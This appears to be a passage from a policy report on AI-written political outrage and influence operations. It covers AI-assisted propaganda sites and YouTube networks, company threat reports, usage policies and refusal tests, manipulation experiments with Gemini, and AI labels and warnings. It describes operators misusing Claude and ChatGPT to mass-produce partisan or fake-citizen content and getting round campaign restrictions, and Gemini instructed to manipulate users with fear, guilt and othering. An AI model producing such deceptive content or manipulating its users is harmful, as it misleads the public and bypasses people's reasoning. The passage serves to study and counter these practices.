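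After YouTube removed the channels, Chan said he had built a studio of 97 presenters, editors and scriptwriters. If many of them worked full time, $135,000 would not have paid them for long. Either the headcount is inflated, most of them worked by the piece, or the business had other income. A large human staff would also mean that AI saved less labour than the repetitive scripts suggest.

The British channels averaged about 21,000 views a video in 2025, which would earn $64 at the same rate. That would more than cover a $26 presenter, and a synthetic voice costs less. But views are spread unevenly around that average, and channels earn advertising money only if YouTube lets them share in it. DFRLab saw advertisements on the war videos but could not tell whether the operators received any of the money.

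Advertising also helps explain which countries' politics these channels cover. According to DFRLab, channel owners have an incentive to target Western countries because they believe audiences there bring in more revenue. An operator can therefore inflame political disputes in a country without living there or caring about the outcome.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

Most investigators find an operation after it has started using AI, so they cannot compare it with its earlier work. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied one operation before and after it adopted AI. DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. It published invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, among a constant supply of ordinary news. One invented story claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts,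 and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

Until September 2023, the site copied its ordinary news almost word for word, largely from the partisan website The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. From 20 September it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers know this because the operators sometimes published the model's notes with the articles. According to some notes, the article took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, or favoured Republicans and showed Democrats in a negative light. Others contained an importance score for the source article, which suggests that a model also helped choose the stories.

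Wack and colleagues collected the 22,889 articles that the site published from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as in an earlier, busier period. They chose that period because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the change. They could not rule out that the operators had changed other things at the same time.

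The site had published a great deal without AI, though. It averaged about 94 articles a day over the eight months, and copying an article is even easier than asking a model to rewrite it. The more important gain may have been control over tone, because the operators could use a model to add partisan hostility to an article that had none, instead of relying on what they could find to copy.

The researchers also conclude that AI broadened the range of topics, but their main evidence is doubtful. They estimated how each article was divided among 28 topics and calculated its entropy, which is higher when an article is spread more evenly across topics. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55%, which the researchers describe as almost double. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but the site as a whole could have covered the same ones as before. Articles on guns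 and crime became more prominent, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. But the site had also changed its sources, which alone might explain that increase.

Wack and colleagues tested whether quality had suffered by showing 880 Americans articles about the invasion of Ukraine, drawn from ten that the site published before the switch to AI and ten from after it. Both kinds made readers substantially more likely to agree with an article's main claim, and the difference between them was not significant. Readers also found the website equally credible. The earlier articles came from established partisan outlets, so the AI versions were about as persuasive as the work of experienced propagandists. The paper reports no results on anger, so it can't show whether the cynical tone had the effect that the operators presumably wanted.

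### What AI companies have caught

Writing original propaganda used to need a large staff. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency employed a team of 400 to produce almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its 2016 US campaign. That is about 2.5 items per person a week, although the team also ran hundreds of pages, accounts and groups.

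Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used the company's Claude models. In one, a man in Bangladesh produced fake news largely by himself. He used software to prompt Claude for invented stories in Bengali that favoured the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents. The operation produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 detailed stories, which other programs turned into videos for rural viewers. He asked for stories that were "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to follow. This is unusually direct evidence of an operator requesting angry text, because outside investigators rarely see operators' prompts.

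Other operators had no fixed side. Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to a French advertising agency, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency used Claude to rewrite a single news story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and to add politics to stories that had none. Anthropic believes that the agency took whichever side its clients paid for. Most of the articles drew little visible response.

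An operation can also exploit anger that already exists. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, a complaint many Americans had independently. They posted their comments alongside links to genuine news about electricity prices. Most got little or no engagement. OpenAI had a stake in this case, since it depends on data centres and one of the two campaigns in the report was connected to accounts that attacked the company.

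In some operations, AI writes only the least angry material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examines a supposed research institute that ranked countries by their "sovereignty". Its website carried bitter attacks on Western governments, including a claim that France was being sold off in parts. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the website's articles, which OpenAI's models had not written.

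#### How far the operations reached

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 means activity is confined to a single community on one platform, category 3 means material has spread through several communities on several platforms, and category 4 means mainstream media have carried it. Anthropic rates eight of the nine operations it describes: one in category 1, three in category 2, three in category 3 and one in category 4. The table includes some of these and five operations from OpenAI's reports.

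| Operation | What AI wrote | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese comments on data centres and tariffs | Short comments | 1 |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | 1 |
| French advertising agency | News articles | 2 |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Headlines and stories | 3 |
| Russian research institute | Promotional posts | 3, lower end |
| Russia's Rybar network | Posts and comments | 3, top end |
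| Campaign for an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Articles and comments | 4, lower end |
| Pro-Russian articles in Africa | Articles and posts | 4, lower end |
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Scripts and posts | 4 |

The category scale is based on where a campaign's material travelled, not how many people read it or what they felt, so a high category does not always mean a large audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) puts the Argentine campaign in category four because regional news outlets carried some of its articles. But the campaign's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, and most of its comments were replies to its own articles.

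The same report describes an operator in the Rybar network who asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single request. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views. Another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concludes that follower numbers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

That seems right, though follower counts may not explain the whole difference in views. The larger account had about 700 times as many followers but got over 2,600 times as many views, and the tweets were also worded differently. Still, better wording would be unlikely to make up for a gap that large.

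Existing audiences mattered in Anthropic's cases too. The operations with the widest genuine reach were those that could use state media, such as radio stations and television channels. Staff and contractors for Russian outlets used Claude as a sub-editor, and at least some of the text went on air. By contrast, Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that some AI-assisted operations rely on large amounts of provocative, low-quality material that gets minimal engagement.

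The ghost creators seem to contradict this, since they built an audience of millions within months. They relied on YouTube's recommendations, which can show a video to people who have never heard of the channel. They also chose subjects by popularity, whereas an operator working for a government has to promote that government's message whether or not anyone wants to hear it.

### Messages for campaigns

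Some covert operations have used language models to support or attack election candidates. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) found at least 686 X accounts that posed as conservatives and posted AI-written replies to real users during the US election campaign. The accounts targeted Republican candidates in primaries and Democrats in general elections, and promoted particular issues. Replies appear in conversations that already have readers, so such accounts need few followers.

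The Kenyan operation that Anthropic stopped was less hostile. Many of its posts praised a minister for preventing a rise in electricity prices, while others claimed that the opposition was falling apart. The operator decided on the message, then used Claude to turn it into dozens of posts that sounded like different citizens. The operator also advertised shops this way. Anthropic found no sign that the posts had reached real people.

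Unlike covert operations, campaigns normally sign their emails and fundraising texts and send them to people who have shared their contact details. Campaign messages may also become angrier if staff keep whichever AI-written appeal raises the most money. The covert cases are a poor guide to how often this happens, because a campaign has a reputation to protect and its supporters can unsubscribe.

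Campaigns also use AI to make video advertisements, in which pictures and voices make the contribution of the text hard to isolate.

### The limits of investigation

The operations in the AI companies' reports reach few people partly because of how the companies find them. The companies can see an operation while the people running it are still writing, and they often close it down before it has an audience, whereas journalists tend to notice videos that are already popular. Comparing the ghost creators' 45 million views with the handful that many state operations received therefore exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of operation.

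Companies also see only how their own models are used. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local computers. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of this, but it would not have known about the reports if the user had edited them elsewhere.

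How sure investigators can be that AI wrote a text depends on the evidence they have. OpenAI and Anthropic can match a published post word for word to their own models' output. Wack and colleagues had notes that a model left behind, and DFRLab found similar leftovers in video descriptions. Riddance had to rely largely on repeated phrases and similarities between channels. Even an exact match shows only where that particular text came from, and Anthropic could not tell what share of the Russian outlets' material had passed through Claude.

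None of these investigations measured whether AI made the material angrier. That would require comparing it with what the same operators wrote, copied or commissioned before they used AI. Such a comparison is possible for DC Weekly because the researchers collected articles from before and after the change. A classifier checked separately on each period could estimate how the level of outrage changed.

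View counts are also only indirect evidence of anger. Operators can buy artificial views, and a Turkish company whose platform Anthropic investigated offered clients control over how many each target would receive. But Riddance judged that the people behind more than 90,000 comments on the ghost creators' channels were probably mostly genuine, and they overlapped substantially with the audiences of other right-leaning channels. There was only about one comment for every 500 views, however, and commenters may be angrier than viewers who don't comment.

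The overlap suggests that many viewers disliked Democrats before they saw the videos. Without them, some would probably have watched another hostile channel. Researchers could use YouTube's sudden removal of 20 channels to test whether the videos made viewers more hostile. They could track whether the network's regular commenters became less hostile on other channels after the removal, compared with similar people who had never watched the network.

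## Evidence on safeguards built into models

AI companies can try to limit outrage before anyone publishes it by setting rules for how people may use their models, training the models to follow certain principles, and running software to detect misuse. But they first have to decide which angry political text is a problem, and they often can't tell from the text alone.

### Where to draw the line

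Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her write to her representative: "My mother missed her dialysis because you cut the night bus. You should be ashamed." Her letter is an ordinary citizen's complaint, though it names a culprit and uses moral-emotional language. If a lobbying firm ordered a thousand versions in the names of invented residents, any one of them could match hers word for word. The two cases differ in who is writing, who is paying and how many letters there are, but a single request doesn't give the model any of that information unless the user includes it.

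The table compares five places where a company could draw the line, with examples of the mistakes each would cause.

| Line | Would wrongly block | Would wrongly allow |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional intensity | A furious but truthful letter from a bereaved parent | A calm, invented report that officials burned ballots |
| Falsehood | Satire, or a corruption claim that nobody can prove yet | A true story about one crime, told by hundreds of fake locals |
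| Fake identity | A dissident's pen name | A signed party leaflet that blames people who did nothing |
| Hidden sponsorship | A pamphlet whose backers fear their government | Rage bait that its author openly publishes for advertising money |
| Volume | A union helping a thousand real members write letters | One forged letter that a newspaper prints |

Emotional intensity is the easiest criterion to measure from the text, but it fits the problem worst. Rebasso's experiments showed that blame can anger readers without any angry words, and a model that removed the blame from a justified complaint would remove its point. Falsehood is a better criterion, but a model can't check a claim about something that happened yesterday without searching. Most of the claims in the ghost creators' scripts also followed real news reports.

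A rule against deceiving people about who is speaking, or how many people agree, would stop the thousand fake residents but allow the woman's letter. It would also allow a signed, roughly accurate article written to infuriate people for money. Newspapers have published such articles for centuries, so a company may reasonably decide that a model need not prevent them.

### What the companies' rules say

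Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, mostly targets deception. It bans fake personas that mislead people about "how widely a view is held", hidden sponsorship of messages meant to influence the public or officials, and networks of outlets that conceal a common source. It also bans false political information, and automated mass messages to voters or officials that hide their artificial origin. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that most of the rules on fake accounts and hidden origins already existed in scattered places, and that the new section covers commercial as well as political deception. A network like the ghost creators' could therefore break the rules even if it were run only for advertising revenue.

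OpenAI focuses more on volume. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban political campaigning and lobbying, along with manipulation and deceit. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Nobody may use ChatGPT to mass-produce campaign emails or posts, even if a person reviews each one. A candidate may use it to draft a speech, because a person will deliver it.

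On a plain reading, the two companies' rules apply to some typical requests as follows.

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A citizen's own angry letter to a legislator | Allowed | Probably allowed, but the ban on lobbying leaves some doubt |
| An angry speech for a candidate | Allowed | Allowed |
| Truthful, signed campaign emails adapted to different groups of voters | Allowed, within privacy rules | Banned |
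| A thousand letters from invented residents | Banned | Banned |

Neither policy sets a limit on anger. The closest rule is Anthropic's ban on using its models to shame or humiliate individuals, which, taken literally, could cover harsh satire of a minister.

Google and Meta have also focused on deception. Google's 2024 policy on generative AI bans deliberately misleading claims about democratic processes. The 2024 terms for Meta's Llama 3 models ban disinformation and fake online engagement.

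#### Why the rules changed

Anthropic's rules used to be much broader. Its 2024 policy banned lobbying officials and advocating any "candidate, party, issue or position", which would have ruled out the letter about the night bus. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) says the company chose this blanket ban because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democracy. The company dropped the ban after users reported that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing.

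The 2025 version of Anthropic's usage policy banned campaign messages targeted with personal data. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, found that the current version no longer contains this rule. It also no longer lists automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use, which would require human review and disclosure of AI. An automated political news site therefore no longer has to meet those two requirements, though it still can't publish falsehoods or pretend to be independent.

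OpenAI has kept its restriction but changed its stated reason. In early 2024, it said it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. It now says the limits give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt. The new reason applies however persuasive the models turn out to be, but it doesn't establish when the restriction should end.

A rule also has no effect unless somebody enforces it. In 2023, Futurism's *This is what it took?* reported that OpenAI was developing a classifier to flag political campaign use. During the 2024 US election campaign, the Mozilla Foundation still got ChatGPT to write personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes, using an ordinary paid account.

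### What training makes models refuse

Companies train models on principles as well as rules. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company designs ChatGPT to avoid manipulating users or hiding relevant facts to nudge them towards a view. This protects the user, but a user who requests an angry post wants to influence other people.

Principles of political balance have a similar gap. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes training Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. The company tests this by comparing how the model responds to requests from across the political spectrum. A model that defended one position at length and gave the opposing one a single sentence would score poorly, but one that wrote equally vicious attacks on both parties might score well.

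Anthropic also tests whether its models refuse the right requests. The April 2026 results cover two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | 95% | 96% |
| Appropriate answers to 600 election requests | 100% | 99.8% |
| Appropriate responses in simulated influence operations | 94% | 90% |

Half of the 600 requests were harmful, such as attempts to create election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Mixing them is a good way to detect excessive caution, since a model that refused everything would score only 50%. Sonnet's score of 99.8% means it got one request wrong.

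A model that handles all 300 harmful requests in a test correctly could still fail on up to about 1% of similar requests. Real operators are a harder problem because their requests may not sound harmful. Someone who asks for one complaint about bus cuts after another may get every one without telling the model anything false.

The simulated influence operations resemble this problem more closely because they spread the work over several steps of a conversation, and both models did worse on them. Anthropic notes that deployed models also have extra monitoring and instructions. The test therefore measures only part of the protection, but it suggests that training alone would fail to prevent a noticeable share of such work.

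Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards to measure the models' abilities, Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic says both would still need substantial human direction. The results suggest that the safeguards caused the refusals, since the models could complete many of the tasks without them.

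#### Refusing to act but agreeing to persuade

*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested models from several companies, including Anthropic, on much more extreme requests. The researchers recorded any attempt to persuade someone of something harmful, even if it would have failed. They also asked the models for direct help on the same topics. Many models refused to help with a harmful act but agreed to persuade somebody else to commit it.

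OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, and a small Llama model refused almost every request to argue for things like human trafficking and torture. GPT-4.1 refused to argue for trafficking but tried to persuade on more than 15% of the topics involving physical violence. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash tried to persuade on most of the harmful topics.

Alibaba's Qwen3 32B often replied without refusing, but what it wrote wasn't persuasive. A study that counted only refusals would have recorded these replies as compliance.

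Newer models may do better. But a model's refusal to promote torture is weak evidence of how it will treat an angry post about taxes, and companies don't want models to refuse most political argument. In the August 2025 persuasion experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, the chatbots agreed to argue the assigned political position in 100% of conversations. This is a failure only to someone who thinks models should never argue for a policy.

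Developers could also train models to answer with less hostility instead of refusing, much as Cheng and colleagues trained a model to balance engagement against polarisation. This would suit a newspaper better than the woman writing about her mother, who has good reason to want an angry letter.

### Testing manipulation on people

Refusal tests measure what a model writes, but they can't show whether the text influences people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health, testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

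The researchers define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason. They call this process harm and treat it as a harm in itself, even if the person doesn't change their mind. Outcome harm occurs when manipulation works and the new belief or behaviour is bad for the person. Under this definition, an angry message that gives readers good evidence is not necessarily manipulative.

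In the policy experiments, participants rated their view of a national issue from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

- **Told to manipulate:** Gemini argued for one side and had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.
- **Given a hidden goal:** Gemini argued for one side without those instructions, and had orders not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
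- **Cards:** Participants read six cards with one-sided arguments and did not talk to an AI.

Afterwards, participants rated the issue again. They could then say they would sign a petition, and could give up some of their bonus (up to $3 in the United States) for what they believed was a donation to a campaign group.

An LLM judge checked Gemini's replies for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, and "othering and maligning", which means treating a group as alien or attacking its character. It found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. Conversations lasted at least five turns. If each reply independently had an 8.8% chance of containing a technique, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. The true figure is probably lower,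 because a model that has used a technique once is likely to use it again in the same conversation.

Both versions of Gemini were better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing them and getting people to agree to sign a petition. Gemini used manipulative techniques more than three times as often when told to, but the two versions did not differ significantly on any of these outcomes. A developer might therefore be able to remove much of the manipulation without making a model less persuasive, but such a safeguard would not necessarily protect people from being persuaded.

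Conversations that contained othering and maligning, the technique closest to outrage, tended to produce more belief change, while those that appealed to fear or guilt tended to produce less. These correlations are weak evidence because the researchers did not assign individual techniques at random or correct for the number of comparisons. Gemini may, for example, have tried fear or guilt mainly on people who were already resisting.

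The researchers did not measure whether participants became angrier. They also excluded the use of models to produce material for influence campaigns, the source of most of the outrage in the known operations. A chatbot that manipulates its user needs a different test from a tool that writes posts for someone else, and a test on this scale exists only for the chatbot.

### Watching accounts as well as replies

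Classifiers can check requests and replies in real time and block some of them. They are most useful when a single message reveals the problem, such as when a user asks for made-up quotations from a politician. To detect messages written in the names of a thousand fake residents, a company has to look across many conversations.

Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier flags 1% of ordinary conversations and only 10% of those belonging to a fake-citizen campaign, because most of the campaign's requests look innocent. A single flag is weak evidence, but over 100 conversations the campaign's account would collect about ten flags and an ordinary account about one. If the company examined every account with at least five flags, it would catch about 98% of such campaigns and examine only 0.3% of ordinary accounts, assuming the flags are independent.

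But ordinary accounts are far more common than campaigns, so among a million accounts that included 100 campaigns, this rule would flag about 98 campaigns and 3,400 innocent users. The problem is made worse because a speechwriter whose work sets off the classifier once will probably set it off again. Somebody has to investigate the flagged accounts before the company can tell which ones are campaigns.

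Rijo points out that Anthropic's policy now lets the company act when it suspects a violation, while the previous version referred to learning of one. The company can therefore stop an operation sooner, but it may also restrict more innocent users. The new policy adds a warning as a milder option.

Account investigations have found real operations, including those Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but nobody outside the companies can tell what share of operations goes undetected. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published error rates for its political classifiers in real use.

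#### How rare is misuse?

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations over one week. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, and elections or voting in 0.51%. Requests that broke the election rules appeared in about 0.002%.

If that last share applies to the whole sample, it amounts to about five conversations, so few that the true rate could plausibly be less than half the estimate or more than double it. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day politics came up in about 10% of conversations and elections in more than 5%, and that misuse remained rare.

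Such a low rate is reassuring about ordinary users but is weaker evidence about the amount of harmful text, because one conversation can produce many posts. The Kenyan operator in Anthropic's threat report ordered them in batches of 50. The figures also cover only the consumer app, and an operator with some technical skill can send requests through other software, as the man in Bangladesh did. A conversation that looked like a sincere complaint would not count as a violation.

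### Persuasion in safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing new models for severe dangers and deciding what safeguards they need before release. Companies disagree about whether these frameworks should cover persuasion.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying it would deal with the risk through its principles for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

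Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company's framework report on Gemini 3 Pro included the first results from its experiments with that model, which Akbulut and colleagues later published in more detail.

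OpenAI's reliance on usage rules has some merit for outrage. Frameworks are meant to detect dangerous new abilities, and writing an infuriating post is not a new ability. GPT-3 was already about as persuasive as ordinary people in experiments by Bai and colleagues. The harm depends mostly on how much text an operator produces and who sees it, and usage rules can address at least the amount of text. However, a company can relax a usage rule without any test showing that it is safe to do so. Frameworks are better suited to chatbots that manipulate their users, because that danger could grow with each new model.

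The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four severe risks that signatories agree to assess in their most capable models. OpenAI signed the code, so it has agreed to assess a risk close to the one it removed from its own framework.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code and the EU's AI Act both define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. They also measured manipulative behaviour, because developers can reliably observe it before release and it might help to predict harmful outcomes. They counted outcomes that fall short of significant harm too, partly because researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, and partly because small harms to many individuals may add up to a large one for society. Outrage fits that last description well. A single post may cool a reader's feelings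 too little to count as significant harm, so a test for significant harm to individuals alone would miss the effect.

### Legitimate speech and open models

Safeguards can burden people who have done nothing wrong. In Anthropic's figures, 5.75% of conversations involve politics and 0.002% break the election rules, which is nearly 2,900 political conversations for every violation. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of political conversations would block about 29 of them for each violation, even if it caught every violation.

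The burden may also fall more heavily on small campaigns. A wealthy campaign that can't use ChatGPT for its emails can pay copywriters, while a volunteer running for a town council may have to write them alone. OpenAI replies that campaigns can still use its tools for research, planning and drafting speeches, and that this frees people to spend more time with voters. That helps, but the volunteer still can't use ChatGPT for the emails. Anthropic's rules would let the volunteer use AI for them, but would also let large campaigns send large numbers of angry messages, provided they are truthful and openly signed.

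Companies can reduce wrongful refusals by testing for them, as Anthropic did with its 300 legitimate requests. The good scores on that test are evidence that a model can refuse obvious misuse without refusing ordinary campaign work. A harder test would include legitimate requests that sound hostile, such as a request for a furious but accurate leaflet about a local scandal.

The other main objection is that safeguards don't reach everyone. Anyone can download an openly released model and run it on their own computer, where its developer can't monitor accounts or add classifiers. Refusals learned in training remain, as the small Llama model in *It's the Thought that Counts* shows, but later training can weaken them. The terms of use still apply, but the developer is unlikely to notice a violation.

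Defenders of safeguards can answer that many operators use commercial models even though open ones are available. Anthropic and OpenAI have caught state propagandists, advertising agencies and lone individuals using their models, which these operators presumably chose because they were better or more convenient. Forcing them to switch to open models slows them down and perhaps lowers the quality of their output.

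That answer is weaker for outrage than for something like hacking, where the most capable models have a large advantage. An angry post about a politician takes little skill to write, and El and Zou's small open models learned from a simulated audience to write more populist speeches. An operator who loses access to Claude may therefore lose little. But to reach readers, the operator still has to publish the posts, usually on a platform that can see how many accounts are posting them.

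## Evidence on platform measures and legal rules

Once an angry AI-written post is public, a platform can label it as AI-written, show it to fewer people, stop paying its author or remove it. Platforms and public bodies can also warn readers in advance, and legislators can make some of these measures compulsory.

### What an AI label changes

AI labels are meant to make readers more critical of a text by disclosing its source. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, probably in the same experiment that Hedrih described. Participants read a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

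The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose 0.11 points more among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than about 18%. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people found the message or whether they meant to share it.

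These messages relied on evidence and covered policies that few people had firm views about. Gallegos and colleagues think a label might matter more for text that sounds personal and human, as many angry posts do.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, also measured anger. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that used facts to argue for a policy. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent "AI generated" badge designed by the European Commission. A third group saw the badge and learned that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and hide that aim.

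| Disclosure | Shift towards the chatbot's side, out of 100 | Anger compared with no disclosure, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | – |
| AI label | 13.1 | +0.02 |
| AI label and persuasive intent | 6.3 | +0.15 |

The label alone changed neither opinions nor anger. Also disclosing the intent roughly halved the persuasion and may have made people slightly angrier. The 0.15-point rise in anger was statistically significant, but the researchers had planned to compare the two disclosure groups with each other, and that difference (0.13 points) was not significant.

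In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98% of the group with no disclosure already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added little information. The two researchers don't extend their result to social media feeds, where readers often can't tell whether an AI wrote what they are reading. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, only 31% of the unlabelled group thought an AI had written the message. The label therefore gave most readers new information, but it still didn't reduce persuasion.

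Participants rated how irritated, angry, aggravated and annoyed they felt while chatting, so the anger scores probably captured annoyance with the chatbot more than anger about politics. Average scores were below 2 out of 7. Rage bait directs anger at somebody else, and neither experiment shows whether a label would reduce that anger.

Labels affect how people rate a text. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that a label made a news article about a proposed policy seem less accurate but had limited other effects. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. Readers can give a text a lower rating and still change their minds after reading it. Labels may also lower the ratings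 of the wrong texts. The Debrief reports on research in which disclosing AI use made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

#### Labels and engagement

A label could still limit outrage if it made people less likely to share a post. In *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, Sørensen describes two experiments in which almost 700 people saw identical posts with different labels. Labelling an emotional post as AI-generated lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points, compared with 27 for an informative post. The emotional posts were typical of travel influencers, such as a personal moment at sunset.

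AI labels may have less effect on political posts. *When the news comes from a bot* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,600 participants, in which an AI label lowered readers' opinion of news, but less so for partisan and conspiratorial stories. People still engaged with those stories and intended to share them. One possible reason is that an influencer's followers want contact with a real person, while an angry partisan mainly wants the story. If so, labels would have the least effect on the posts that cause the most outrage.

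#### How often platforms apply labels

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They collected 10,722 posts and had experts examine 500 of them. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that the experts identified. The researchers also uploaded material from ten popular AI tools, all of it containing standard hidden marks of its origin, and the platforms labelled 61% of it.

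The audit covered only images and video, so it provides no evidence about labels on text. Labelling only some AI content can also increase people's belief in misleading AI content that has no label, according to research cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

Labels can reduce engagement, which gives platforms a financial reason to keep them discreet. Michael Wessel, one of the researchers behind the influencer experiments, told Sørensen that many platforms deliberately make theirs easy to overlook. YouTube announced in May 2026 that it would make its labels much more prominent.

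### Warning readers

Disclosing intent worked where disclosing the source did not, but an operator who hides behind fake accounts won't disclose their intent. A platform or school could give a general warning instead. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a persuasive chatbot, some participants read that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively.

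The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 60%. On a scale from 0 to 100, however, the average reduction was 2.06 points, only about a quarter of the 8.42-point average shift without a warning. The two figures probably differ because the chatbots' persuasiveness varied greatly between tests, and averaging percentages weights the tests differently from averaging points.

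In one experiment, the chatbot used either facts or emotional appeals, chosen at random. The warning's effect did not vary significantly across strategies and topics, so it may protect people from emotional appeals about as well as from factual ones. In the other experiment, some participants were also told which side the chatbot would take, which gave no clear extra protection. A platform might therefore be able to warn people without knowing what each message argues for.

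Both teams measured opinions straight after the conversation, so we don't know how quickly the protection fades. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people may get used to a disclosure they see often. Orchinik and Rand also did not measure anger.

Their chatbots also argued against the view of any participant who clearly held one, whereas rage bait usually matches what people already suspect. Warnings may work less well on messages people want to hear. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users, with 2,610 participants. Explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had limited effect on whether people followed its advice. The study tested personal advice rather than politics, so the comparison is loose, but it gives a reason to doubt that a warning would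 halve a partisan channel's effect on its fans.

A warning can also weaken honest persuasion. Disclosure halved the influence of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot, even though an automated fact-check rated 95.7% of its claims as accurate. Participants who learned of the chatbot's aim also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), 3,600 Americans and Britons judged descriptions of campaign outreach. They found it less acceptable when it came from an AI, and also when it openly set out to persuade. An honest campaign that discloses its methods would therefore be at a disadvantage to a covert one.

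Some platforms use a different kind of prompt that asks people to reconsider a hostile post before they publish it. This could help someone who is writing in anger and would later regret the post. It would not stop an operator who deliberately chose the angriest of twenty drafts, though it might make a few readers hesitate before adding an angry comment.

### Detecting AI text

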